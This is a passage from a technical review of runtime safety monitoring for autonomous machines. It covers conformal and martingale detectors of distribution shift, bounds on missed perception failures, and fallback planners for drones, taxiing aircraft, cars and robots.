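The detection rate after 250 observations is also low because the detector ranks each new score among all earlier ones, including those that came after the change. After 250 more observations, half of the scores in the comparison come from the new conditions, so those conditions begin to look normal. If the evidence has not reached the threshold by then, it may never do so.

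Engineers can prevent this by ranking every new score among the same calibration cases, but sharing the calibration set makes the p-values dependent. Suppose 55% of nominal cases get a p-value below 0.5 instead of the expected 50%, a common deviation with 99 calibration cases. If a cautious bet multiplies the wealth by 1.1 for a p-value below 0.5 and by 0.9 otherwise, the wealth then grows on nominal data and typically reaches 100 after about 900 observations. Hennhöfer and colleagues warn for this reason that Ville's bound does not automatically cover p-values from a fixed calibration set.

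*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) solves this by updating the odds after each new score. The 99 calibration scores leave 100 gaps, counting the two ends, and the first new score is equally likely to fall into each. If it falls into the 40th, that gap is probably wide, so the next score has a 2 in 101 chance of falling there and a 1 in 101 chance of falling into each of the others. Bets at these updated odds are fair even though the p-values are dependent.

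Shaer and colleagues (2026) proposed a cruder solution, which makes a deduction from every bet to allow for possible error in the reference set. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) combines this deduction with restarts. At each step, the detector divides its wealth between cash, a bet that the scores have risen and a bet that they have fallen. Engineers need to choose only the permitted false alarm probability and the confidence in the reference set. If these are 5% and 95%, the overall probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 9.75%.

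The correction for having a limited number of reference cases makes small shifts undetectable. At 95% confidence, it equals a shift in the average p-value of 0.043 with 1,000 reference cases and 0.136 with 100. Liu and colleagues' guarantee on detection delay covers only shifts larger than this correction. It also excludes changes that spread the scores out but leave the average p-value at 0.5.

For large enough shifts, they prove that the delay grows with the logarithm of the quiet period. They also prove that this growth is unavoidable for any detector that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, even one given both distributions in advance.

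In one simulation, the scores rose by one standard deviation. The older detector with the fee but without restarts had a median delay of 24 observations when the shift came immediately and 216 when it came after 4,000 nominal observations. With the later shift, that detector took 245 observations to detect 90% of the shifts, while the restarted detector took 72.

Another experiment used a photograph classifier, with its uncertainty about each image as the score. After 8,000 clean photographs, the images became heavily corrupted, for example by noise or blur. With 1,000 reference photographs, the median detection delay was 51 images with restarts and 245 without. The detector with restarts caught 82% of the shifts within 100 images, while neither older method caught any that quickly.

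False alarm rates stayed below the 5% limit, except that a standard conformal martingale reached 10% when the reference set had 4,000 photographs and the quiet period lasted at least 500 images. The experiment used only ten random seeds, so the 10% rate may reflect a single unlucky sequence of clean photographs.

### Adapting to mild shifts

The detectors described so far raise an alarm for any change they can detect, even a harmless one. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) gives an example from robot training. People demonstrated a task at tables of three slightly different colours, one colour after another, and a conformal martingale rose sharply when the colour changed. That alarm is unnecessary if the robot can handle all three colours.

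*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses two martingales to try to separate mild shifts from harmful ones. The main martingale is computed from the model's errors, so it needs the true labels. The secondary one uses only the inputs. When the secondary martingale detects a covariate shift, the system starts to estimate the density ratio and reweights the calibration cases, as in weighted conformal prediction. The main martingale continues with the reweighted p-values and raises an alarm only if the model's errors are still unusual.

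Which martingales rise also indicates the cause. For the taxiing aircraft, the main martingale would bet on the difference between the camera's estimate and an independent position measurement. A few more cloudy days might raise only the secondary martingale, which indicates a mild covariate shift that reweighting can handle. If heavy rain raises both, the covariate shift is too extreme for reweighting. If only the main martingale rises, the likely cause is a concept shift, for example because someone recalibrated a heading sensor incorrectly.

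Prinster and colleagues tested the mild case on a survey of medical spending. After 500 observations, they changed the mix of people in a way that did not harm the predictions, and the prediction sets still contained the true value at least 90% of the time. A standard conformal martingale still raised alarms, while WATCH avoided them and produced narrower prediction sets.

In a test on small photographs, the brightness increased in steps while the share of unaltered images fell. With the mildest change and more than half of the images unaltered, the standard martingale soon raised an alarm and WATCH did not. At medium severity, with 40% unaltered, WATCH's evidence of drift rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. WATCH raised an alarm at the highest severity, with 30% unaltered. These results are averages over only five runs.

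They measured the delay after a concept shift on three datasets, with 200 runs each. The first three columns of results use a 1% limit on ever raising a false alarm, and the last uses an ARL of at least 20,000. The comparison method tracks how often the prediction sets miss the true value:

| Data | WATCH | Standard martingale | Tracking missed values | WATCH with ARL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
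| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 |

WATCH detected drift about as fast as the standard martingale, so its ability to adapt barely slowed it. It was more than three times as fast as tracking missed values, probably because a yes-or-no miss carries less information than the size of the error. Relaxing the guarantee to an average sped up detection by only 14 to 34 observations.

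The 1% limit in WATCH applies if the relation between inputs and answers is unchanged and the weights, which estimate how the inputs have shifted, are exactly right. Poor weights can therefore cause an alarm even when the model still works well. Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their original theorem, which a counterexample with three observations shows to be false. It omitted the condition that new data may depend on which values came before but not on their order. This condition holds in the setting they tested, so their experiments remain valid, though none used data from a robot or vehicle.

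### Why consecutive frames break the bound

Observations from the same drive are not exchangeable. Suppose an unusual road sign stays in view for 20 frames and each frame has a p-value below 0.5. The simple bet multiplies the evidence by 1.5 for each frame, raising it from 1 to more than 3,000. The detector has counted the same harmless sign 20 times, and the 1% limit on false alarms no longer applies.

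Luo and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole episode as one observation and picking a single random image from it. A machine without natural episodes, such as a warehouse robot that runs all day, can instead use samples spaced far enough apart that one no longer helps to predict the next. If the gap is ten minutes, the simple bet needs at least two hours to reach a threshold of 100.

Whole episodes can also arrive in a non-random order. Aircraft that taxi from morning to night produce a run of evening episodes every day, and the day-to-night simulation shows that about 14 of these can trigger an alarm. If the fleet's designers allowed for evening operation, that alarm is false for the operator, even though the episodes are not exchangeable. Picking one random episode per day removes the daily pattern, but the recency detector would then need at least 13 days to raise an alarm. Seasonal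 changes would still cause alarms unless the reference episodes covered a whole year and the new ones did not arrive in seasonal order.

A detector can accumulate evidence within a single run by betting against a model of how the system moves from one state to the next. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes monitors of this kind, which do not assume exchangeability. Suppose a model gives a taxiing aircraft a 90% chance of staying within half a metre of its present distance from the centreline over the next second. A bet at those odds is fair even though successive positions are closely related, because the model already accounts for the present position. The false alarm bound then depends on the model, so the evidence can grow without any drift if the model's probabilities were wrong from the start.

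## Can the rate of missed dangers be bounded as well?

The bounds so far limit how often a monitor stops a machine needlessly, but not how often it misses a danger, because they rely on calibration with nominal data alone. Engineers can bound the miss rate by applying the same ranking argument to dangerous cases.

### Calibrating on dangerous cases

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) developed this method in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* for warning systems that forecast what will happen next. For example, a driver-assistance system might forecast how close another car will come in the next few seconds. The engineers search their recordings for situations in which a car did come too close, and note the distance the system had forecast each time. The calibration set contains only these dangerous situations.

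Say there are 99 of them, and the 95th smallest forecast is 12 metres. The system correctly forecast a small distance in most of these cases, but in a few it wrongly forecast a large one. The engineers then make the system warn whenever its forecast is below 12 metres. As before, a new case that is exchangeable with the 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. Only the top five positions produce no warning, so the miss rate is 5%.

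In general, the miss rate is at most

ε + 1/(|A| + 1)

Here ε is the tolerance the engineers set, and |A| is the number of dangerous cases. The second term allows for rounding, because the tolerance rarely corresponds to a whole number of positions. To keep the total at 5%, the engineers set ε to 5% minus that term.

This bound holds however poor the forecasts are. It also does not depend on how common danger is in operation, so engineers can seek out dangerous scenes without invalidating it. But it does not limit false alarms. Limiting both errors requires two thresholds, one from dangerous cases and one from nominal cases, and they may conflict. Suppose 95% of perception failures have an anomaly score above 3, while 95% of nominal images score below 5. An alarm threshold of 3 causes too many false alarms and a threshold of 5 misses too many failures, a conflict that only a better score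 can resolve.

### Driver warnings and robot grasps

Luo and colleagues tested the driver warning on two public collections of recorded drives, nuScenes (from Boston and Singapore) and a larger one from Lyft. An existing network predicted the movements of other road users. A case counted as dangerous if a road user came within a set distance of the car, and road users in the car's direction of travel counted as closer than those to the side. The researchers took one trajectory from each scene, which left only 50 to 70 dangerous cases for calibration.

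Averaged over 100 random splits of the data, the miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting. On nuScenes, the system raised false alarms on well below 1% of the safe trajectories. These figures describe how well the system anticipates close encounters, which are far more common than crashes and may be easier to foresee.

The miss rate also varied widely around its average. With a 4% tolerance on the Lyft data, its variance across trials was 0.0019. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than the tolerance, though Luo and colleagues call such variances low. Chance alone would produce a similar spread with about 50 dangerous cases each for calibration and testing, so the result supports their claim that the misses are not strongly correlated. With this much spread, a single trial could easily have a miss rate of 8%.

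Their other experiment used a network that predicts whether a robot's gripper will manage to pick up and carry a simulated object, so a danger here is a failed grasp. With a 5% tolerance, the system missed 5% of the failures and raised a false alarm on 11% of the successful grasps. With a 10% tolerance, it missed 10% of the failures and the false alarm rate fell to 4%. So no threshold on this score can keep both rates at 5%.

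When the researchers replaced the network's prediction with random numbers, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the false alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

### The first failure in a run

A taxiing aircraft's monitor makes a new decision for every image, and successive images are closely related. In their taxiing study, Sinha and colleagues extend the method to whole runs by calibrating on one anomaly score from each recorded run with a fault, taken at the first image where the camera's error exceeds the permitted limit. The ranking argument then applies to runs instead of images.

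This is enough because a fault is missed only if the monitor has raised no alarm by that first moment. An earlier alarm in the same run also counts as in time, so the repeated checks that raise the false alarm rate over an episode can only lower the miss rate.

Their bound has three terms:

miss rate ≤ δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV

The first term, δ, is the risk tolerance the engineers choose. The second is the rounding allowance again, but |A| now counts only the recorded runs in which perception failed. The third is the total variation distance between the distributions of first failures during calibration and in service, where each failure is described by the aircraft's true state, its estimated state and the anomaly score. With δ at 5% and 99 recorded failures, the first two terms add up to 6%. If the third is 10 percentage points, the bound rises to 16%.

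To make the third term zero, engineers have to calibrate in the same mix of conditions that the aircraft will meet in service and with the same controller, because the controller influences where the aircraft is when the camera fails. In the study, a supervisor program that knew the true position triggered the fallback at the first fault of each calibration run. Even then, the bound is best read as a share of all runs in which perception would have failed if no alarm had come earlier. Early alarms remove the easy cases, so the monitor may miss a larger share of the faults that still occur.

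Sinha and colleagues checked the bound in a flight simulator with random weather. They calibrated on 100 runs, a small amount of data compared with the 40,000 images used to train the network, and tested on 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every tolerance, and the false alarm rate per run was close to zero even at a total tolerance of 5%. But the test weather came from the same random mix as the calibration weather, so the third term was zero by design. The experiment confirms the first two terms but doesn't show how the monitor would perform on an unforeseen fault.

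Some monitors have to recognise every critical frame, whereas an emergency stop needs only the first alarm. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) handles the stricter case by calibrating on the hardest frame of each run, the one that least resembles the target event. This gives a looser threshold and probably more false alarms.

### How many failures are enough?

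To limit misses to 5%, the engineers need more than 19 recorded failures, because 1/(|A| + 1) must be below 5%, where |A| is the number of recorded failures. With 19 or fewer, the published method can meet this limit only by raising an alarm constantly. A 1% limit requires more than 99 failures.

A better rule would not reduce false alarms much. Luo and colleagues prove that if a warning system uses only the order of the scores and has T dangerous cases, its false alarm rate is at least 1 − (T + 1)ε, where ε is now the total limit on misses. With ten recorded failures and a 5% limit, at least 45% of safe cases must trigger an alarm.

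The monitor is fragile when the number of failures is just above the minimum. With 20 to 39 failures and a 5% limit, the threshold depends on a single case, the failure that looked least dangerous. If that case was mislabelled or was a freak event, the monitor may raise alarms almost all the time. Luo and colleagues suggest collecting about 30 failures for a 5% limit, which is still in this range.

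The bound is an average over the failures that the engineers happened to collect, just as the false alarm bound is an average over calibration sets. With 20 failures, a particular monitor has a 36% chance of missing more than 5% of dangers and a 12% chance of missing more than 10%. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses no more than 5%, the engineers need at least 59 failures, with the threshold low enough to catch them all. The conventional formula that Luo and colleagues use for comparison implies roughly 600, but it is loose when a monitor catches every recorded failure.

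### Failures of a new kind

Suppose a fifth of the camera failures in service come from dirt on the lens, which never occurred during calibration, and these failures look nothing like the recorded ones. If the other failures are unchanged, the total variation distance is 20 percentage points, and the bound in the earlier example rises from 6% to 26%. Nobody knows this proportion before deployment, and nobody can estimate it from the calibration data, because they contain no dirty lenses.

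The remedies used for prediction sets help little here. Robust conformal prediction needs a limit on the size of the shift, which nobody knows. Adaptive conformal prediction can accommodate any shift, as *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) notes, but it adjusts in response to its errors, so a monitor calibrated on failures would need more failures before it could adjust.

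A monitor with a weak bound may still detect the new failures, depending on its score. The taxiing monitor uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which tends to rise for any unfamiliar image, so a dirty lens may well trigger it.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the opposite score. A person watches a robot and stops any run that looks unsafe, and the monitor then raises an alarm whenever the robot comes close to a state in which the person intervened. This works with as few as 25 unsafe examples and needs no separate calibration set. The researchers used it to predict when a camera-guided drone would fail to fly through a gate. But the monitor would probably miss a failure unlike any of the recorded ones. The two scores can therefore behave very differently on new failures even if they have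 the same guarantee on known ones.

A miss rate measured on chance errors also does not hold against someone who deliberately corrupts the sensor data. Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that an adversary's errors have no rate from which to calculate a risk.

### What no detector can promise

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no detector can learn from nominal data alone and still catch every kind of novelty. They call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on nominal data, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable error rate as its training set grows, for every pair of nominal and OOD distributions under consideration.

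The rate of missed dangers cannot be bounded if any pair of nominal and OOD distributions is allowed. Where the two distributions overlap, the same image can be nominal or OOD. The best decision then depends on how often that image occurs among OOD inputs, and the training data contain no OOD inputs.

Fang and colleagues prove that learning can still be impossible for detectors of limited complexity even if no image can belong to both distributions. In this setting, learning is possible with standard fully connected networks only if the number of different inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets that condition, but it can produce so many different images that the theorem gives little practical assurance.

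*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed the restriction on the detector and let the amount of training data vary from case to case. Detection was still impossible in general, because any finite set of training images fits infinitely many nominal distributions. An image that falls between the training examples may be a rare nominal one or something new.

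They also found that detection can be learned under some conditions, for example when nominal and OOD inputs are at least a minimum distance apart, or when one of the two distributions is smooth and separate from the other. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that detection can work when OOD images differ clearly in content and style, but that one algorithm shouldn't be expected to work everywhere. A cow on the runway might satisfy the distance condition, but rain does not, because a runway goes from dry to wet gradually.

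Collecting more data in operation also has a limit. In their paper on recency prediction, Luo and colleagues note that a test can guarantee its false alarm rate for any data but generally cannot guarantee how soon it will detect a shift. As the shift shrinks, the evidence per observation, D, approaches zero, so the shortest possible delay, ln γ / D, grows without bound.

The car's prediction errors have a standard deviation of 1 metre. If γ, the average run length before a false alarm, is set to 20,000 observations, the best possible detector needs about 20 observations to detect a 1-metre rise in the average error. It needs about 2,000 to detect a rise of 10 centimetres, and about 200,000 to detect a rise of 1 centimetre.

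*Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) extends the limit to cases where several distributions count as nominal. The limit then depends on the distance from the new data to the nearest nominal distribution. An operator who accepts many kinds of weather as normal will therefore need longer to notice a fault that resembles one of them.

Small shifts are often harmless, because a shift with a total variation distance of 0.001 changes the probability of any event by at most 0.1 percentage points. But even that much can matter for accidents, because they are rare. If one run in 100,000 normally ends in a crash, such a shift could raise the crash rate about a hundredfold.

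### Supplying the failures in advance

Engineers can reply that they need protection only against the shifts their machine is likely to meet. Sinha and colleagues consider an aircraft trained on American runways that is about to operate in Europe. Its operator knows that the conditions will differ and can fly or simulate some trials there first. Because the method needs only dozens of failures, recalibrating for each new setting is practical.

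Simulation can supply failures that would be too dangerous to cause in reality. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) used it to develop warnings for test pilots flying an aircraft whose handling is not fully known. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre with randomly varied aircraft properties until they had 50 runs in which sideways acceleration reached the limit of 0.5 g. They then calibrated on the aircraft's state a quarter of a second before it reached the limit in each run, so a later warning counts as a miss.

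They repeated this with ten sets of simulated runs and tested on 500 trajectories. The average miss rate stayed below the bound. However, a pilot needs about a quarter of a second just to begin to react, so a warning that early leaves very little time. The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft is one more random draw from the simulated range. If its properties lie outside that range, or if the simulation's simplified linear equations describe it badly, the total variation term applies again, and its size is unknown.

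The choice of calibration failures matters as much as their realism. Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration failures come from rain and ten from a misaligned camera. A monitor can meet a 10% limit on misses by catching every rain failure and none of the camera failures. If misaligned cameras cause half the failures in service, the monitor will miss half of all failures.

Engineers can avoid this problem by calibrating on each known kind of failure separately and using the most cautious of the resulting thresholds. The limit then applies to each kind, and so to any mixture of them. This method causes more false alarms and needs more data; five kinds of failure at a 5% limit require at least 100 recorded failures. Engineers can also withhold one kind from calibration and test the monitor on it. A monitor that fails this test is unlikely to do well on an unforeseen kind of failure, though passing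 does not guarantee that it will.

This makes calibration on supplied failures a sound way to control known hazards, provided the simulated or induced faults resemble the real ones. It does not help control unknown hazards. Service records can at least reveal a mismatch between the faults used for calibration and those that occur in operation. If a monitor with a true miss rate of 5% meets five independent failures, the chance that it misses two or more is only about 2%. Two misses in the first five failures would be a strong reason to stop relying on the calibration, but by then the monitor would have missed two real dangers.

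## What should the system do once the alarm sounds?

A fallback can itself be dangerous. For example, a drone that lands immediately after losing its camera might come down on a busy road. Designers therefore must ensure that a safe fallback is available whenever an alarm might sound. They must also decide how drastic the response should be and when the normal controller can take over again.

### Keeping an escape route open

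Sinha and colleagues give a precise definition of a recovery set, the safe states in which the machine can remain without the failed component. A set R qualifies if there is a control rule π, the recovery policy, such that

f(x, π(g(x)), w) lies in R for every state x in R and every disturbance w

Here f gives the machine's next state, w stands for disturbances such as gusts of wind, and g(x) is what the machine can still measure after the failure. For the drone, one recovery set consists of the states where it is at rest on the ground and away from the road, and the recovery policy is to leave the motors off. If the drone is high enough and has open sky above it, climbing steadily also works, because it requires only internal sensors for orientation and speed.

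The drone must also be able to reach a recovery set from wherever it is. Fallback-Safe MPC, the planner that Sinha and colleagues built for this purpose, makes two plans at every time step. The nominal plan uses the camera's estimates, while the fallback plan uses only the sensors that would still work without the camera. Each time step has four parts:

1. Take the camera's estimate of the state and allow for the largest error that the designers tolerate.
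2. Work out every state the machine could pass through on the fallback plan, given that error and the worst disturbances.
3. Accept the fallback plan only if all of these states are safe and the plan ends in a recovery set.
4. Make both plans start with the same action, and carry out that action.

Because the plans share their first action, if an alarm sounds at the next time step, the machine is already following a fallback plan that it checked while the camera was still reliable. It completes that plan without a new position estimate.

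For the taxiing aircraft, the fallback is to brake, and the only remaining measurement is its speed. The designers tolerate errors of up to 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading, and the aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline. Suppose it needs 20 metres to stop and appears to be pointing straight down the runway. A 7-degree heading error would carry it 2.4 metres sideways as it brakes. With the position error added, braking is safe only if the camera places the aircraft within about 2.3 metres of the centreline, so the planner has to keep it there.

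Sinha and colleagues compared their planner, Fallback-Safe MPC, with simpler ones on a simulated drone in wind, using a monitor that detected camera failures perfectly. In one test, the drone had to cross a road. A planner that looked for a landing place only after the camera had failed came down on the road. Fallback-Safe MPC slowed the drone before anything had failed and kept the ground on the near side within reach. It crossed only when it had found a route from which the drone could land on the far side.

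In the flight simulator, the researchers combined the planner with the monitor they had calibrated on recorded camera failures. That monitor raised hardly any false alarms in its 900 test runs. At a risk tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. When the researchers simulated the stopped aircraft without the fallback, over 80% failed.

Up to a fifth of the stops were therefore unnecessary in hindsight. The alarms may still have been correct, because the study counts any camera error above the tolerated limit as a fault, including errors that would have done no harm. For the same reason, a missed fault does not always take the aircraft off the runway.

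The bound on missed faults also bounds safety failures for the whole system, because the fallback works whenever the alarm comes in time. This assumes that the remaining sensors stay accurate and that disturbances stay within their assumed limits. Rain could break the second assumption just as it obscures the camera's view, because a wet runway lengthens the stopping distance. The planner therefore has to allow for wet braking even when the runway is dry.

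### A fallback that keeps driving

A car in traffic often cannot simply stop, so Contreras and colleagues designed a fallback that keeps driving under more cautious assumptions. In their system, SODA-MPC, ten small networks predict where a pedestrian will walk, and the planner normally avoids the average of their predictions. When the predictions differ too much, the planner discards them and avoids every point the pedestrian could reach at 4.5 metres per second, a fast run.

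This reachable set grows quickly. The simulated road is 7.2 metres wide, and after 1.6 seconds a pedestrian who starts at one edge could be anywhere across it, so a car that always planned around the whole set would rarely pass a pedestrian.

The researchers ran each planner in 20 simulations. The pedestrian crossed normally in ten of them, and in the other ten turned after 1.3 seconds and ran straight at the car. With a normal pedestrian, SODA-MPC completed its task in 60% of runs, compared with 70% for the same planner without a monitor, a difference of one run. When the pedestrian ran at the car, SODA-MPC had no collisions, but the planner without a monitor had some. A planner that used the conformal regions of Lindemann and colleagues also had collisions, because the calibration data contained no such behaviour. A planner that always avoided the full reachable set had no collisions, but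 it consistently failed to reach its goal.

Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety. A planner that hit the pedestrian in a quarter of runs would still have a 6% chance of the same result.

The monitor checked the networks about five times per second. With normal pedestrians, it raised a false alarm in 12 of 270 checks, or 4.4%, close to the calibrated rate of 4%. After the pedestrian turned towards the car, it raised an alarm in 210 of 230 checks, or 91.3%. The 20 misses were all in the first two checks, so in every run the alarm came at the third check, about 0.6 seconds after the pedestrian turned. In that time, the gap between a car travelling at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian running towards it shrinks by more than 8 metres. The pedestrian started about 40 metres ahead, which left room for this delay.

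Contreras and colleagues also tested the monitor with Trajectron++, a much larger prediction model, on recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. They flagged a pedestrian's whole trajectory if the model's uncertainty exceeded the threshold at any time step. The monitor raised false alarms on 869 of 6,230 normal trajectories (13.9%), although it was again calibrated for a rate of about 4%.

The 4% applies to a single moment, but a trajectory has up to 41 moments at which the monitor could exceed the threshold. If the moments were independent, the longest trajectories would have a false alarm rate of 81%. The measured rate is only about what four independent checks would produce, because successive moments are similar and some trajectories were shorter.

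The researchers altered 230 trajectories so that the pedestrian headed for the car, and the monitor missed 19 of them (8.3%). The miss rate would probably be higher for a moving car, because the test counted alarms however late they came, and all the altered trajectories had the full 41 time steps, which gave the monitor more chances to flag them. The car followed its recorded route, so the test did not show whether an alarm would have prevented a collision.

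### Judging what the anomaly means

An alarm shows that a scene is unfamiliar, but not whether it is dangerous or which fallback to use. A drone's camera may accurately locate a landing site on a building that is on fire. Language models can often recognise such dangers, but they may take many seconds to answer.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) therefore divides the task between a fast check and a slow one. For the fast check, its system, AESOP, turns each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with embeddings from earlier, uneventful operation. This check runs 20 times per second on an onboard computer. It is 357 times as fast as a query to GPT-4 over the network, which implies that such a query took up to 18 seconds. It also detected anomalies better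 than GPT-4, even with an embedding model of only 120 million parameters.

If the fast check finds something unusual, a language model decides whether the drone can carry on or should head for one of several recovery sets, such as another landing site or a holding zone. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 15 metres during a three-second wait, so it may no longer be able to reach a landing site that was within reach when the alarm sounded. Until the answer arrives, AESOP's planner therefore allows only movements that keep every recovery set within reach and the original task possible.

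On a simulated quadrotor, Sinha and colleagues compared AESOP with Fallback-Safe MPC, which plans a fallback but does not account for the language model's delay. They also tested a planner that looked for a fallback route only after the model had returned its output. They concluded that accounting for the delay is essential. In hardware tests, a quadrotor had to land on a red box, divert to a blue box or a holding zone if necessary, and ignore harmless clutter.

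AESOP's safety depends on a maximum waiting time, which engineers can estimate by testing typical network delays in the field. A slower answer would break the guarantee, so the drone should have a default recovery set for that case. The fast check's threshold is a percentile of earlier scores, without a conformal guarantee. The lack of a guarantee matters less here than for an emergency stop, because the language model can let the drone continue after a false alarm.

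*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow reasoning before the alarm. During normal operation, FORTRESS occasionally has a vision-language model find places that match a description such as "empty flat roofs" and stores their coordinates. Querying the model can take several seconds, but the stored coordinates are available as soon as the alarm sounds.

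Some of the places the model picked were close to people or cars, so FORTRESS also checks for dangers along the way. A reasoning model lists kinds of danger in advance, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, the software describes the objects near each point on a possible route and compares the description's embedding with each danger on the list. It treats a point as dangerous if its description is closer to one of these dangers than almost all descriptions from safe operation are. A motion planner then looks for a route around the dangerous points.

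Conformal calibration sets the threshold for each danger separately. With ten dangers and a 1% error rate for each, up to 10% of safe descriptions could count as dangerous. The planner might then find no route.

Ganai and colleagues tested the danger check on descriptions recorded by ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. They compared three embedding models with language models that judged each description directly:

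| Method | Dangers missed | Safe descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 | 18% | 2% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI | 41% | 13% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 49% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 60% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 30% |

The best version of FORTRESS had the highest balanced accuracy, at 90% compared with 87% for o3-mini, but it missed more than three times as many dangers. Balanced accuracy gives missed dangers and false alarms equal weight, while on an escape route a missed danger is usually worse than a detour. This version used the Qwen2 embedding model, which was the weakest of the three tested on both of the study's synthetic datasets, so engineers could not have picked it from those results. FORTRESS's advantage is its speed, since a slow language model cannot check every point on a route in an emergency.

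### Handing control back

Fallback-Safe MPC never returns control to the normal controller during a run. An aircraft that brakes to a stop for a short rain shower stays there until someone intervenes. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that returning control would require a more complex statistical analysis. Their bound covers only the first camera fault in a run.

SODA-MPC, at the other extreme, chooses a controller afresh at every check. The car can return to normal operation about 0.2 seconds after a false alarm, so false alarms cause little disruption. But if the score hovers around the threshold, the system may switch back and forth many times. This chattering wears out actuators and can make the machine unstable.

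One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period in fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues tested it in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) on a simulated delivery robot that has to stay within 1 metre of its path. A learned controller drives until the robot nears the edge of the region from which a simple path-following controller can recover. The researchers simulated about 1.2 million recoveries and set the dwell time to the longest one from within that region, 12.45 seconds.

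On a square track, a deliberately undertrained learned controller strayed up to 2.75 metres from the path. With the fallback, the largest deviation was 0.94 metres, which met the robot's safety requirement. But the robot's average speed fell from 0.81 to 0.50 metres per second, the simple controller's top speed. Even with a fully trained controller, the average fell from 0.73 to 0.49. The robot evidently spent much of the track in fallback.

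The safety analysis had also predicted a maximum deviation of only 0.68 metres. The track's sharp corners created situations that the simulated recoveries had not covered.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaced the timer with a condition on the robot's position and heading. Control returns when

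V(x) ≤ αc

where V measures the remaining error, c marks a zone around the path in which the safe controller provably reduces that error, and α is a safety factor of at most 1. The fallback then lasts only as long as the recovery. Values of α between 0.8 and 1 made little difference in simulation, probably because this zone lies well inside the region that triggers the fallback.

The newer design also has two safe controllers, one that can recover from more situations and one that drives faster. The normal controller keeps control as long as at least one of them could recover from the predicted state. During a recovery, the system may switch only to a safe controller with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so it cannot switch back and forth indefinitely. In an idealised simulation, having two safe controllers gave the normal one slightly more freedom. The robot was 0.44 metres off its path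 on average when the fallback took over, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres with only one safe controller.

In that simulation, the system had to predict only one control step ahead, or 0.05 seconds, to keep the robot within 1 metre of its path in every run. The researchers then repeated the test with a real robot on circular tracks and injected faults into the normal controller. These are the totals for all tracks and safe controllers:

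| Prediction horizon | Takeovers by a safe controller | Safety violations | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The safety proof left out wheel slip and motor delays, so the fallback had to start much earlier on the real robot. All three violations at the 0.5-second horizon came from the version with two safe controllers, when the system switched directly to the faster one. Neither controller had any violations at that horizon when used alone, so the failures came from having both available.

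With a horizon of 0.6 seconds, the robot also completed three runs on an urban test track under a learned controller. Excluding the start and end of each run, it needed one takeover per run on average, and none lasted much more than a second. Its largest deviation was 0.41 metres.

These robots can measure their own position independently of the learned controller. If the alarm was about the camera, the machine also needs evidence that the camera is reliable again. One check without an alarm is not enough, because a monitor that misses 10% of bad images would return control on one bad image in ten. Waiting for several such checks helps less than it seems to, since successive images are similar and the monitor may miss all of them for the same reason. An independent measurement, such as a sufficiently accurate GPS position, is better evidence.

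### Matching the response to the evidence

Many alarms do not require a full stop. Slowing down is often a good first response because braking distance falls with the square of speed. Suppose a car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and its monitor has a delay of 0.6 seconds, as in the SODA-MPC simulations. At 10 metres per second, the car travels 16 metres between the change and coming to a stop. At half that speed, it travels 5.5 metres.

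The planner can also widen its safety margins in steps. It might first assume that a pedestrian could move at 1.5 metres per second in any direction, then 3, and finally 4.5, so that the area to avoid after two seconds has a radius of 3, 6 or 9 metres. But overly wide margins can leave no free path, as in Prashar's traffic simulations. Wider margins therefore work best with a lower speed.

Blending is another gradual response, in which the machine carries out a weighted average of the normal and safe controllers' commands. It avoids sudden switches, but Jäger and colleagues (2026) warn that the two commands may cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the machine straight into it.

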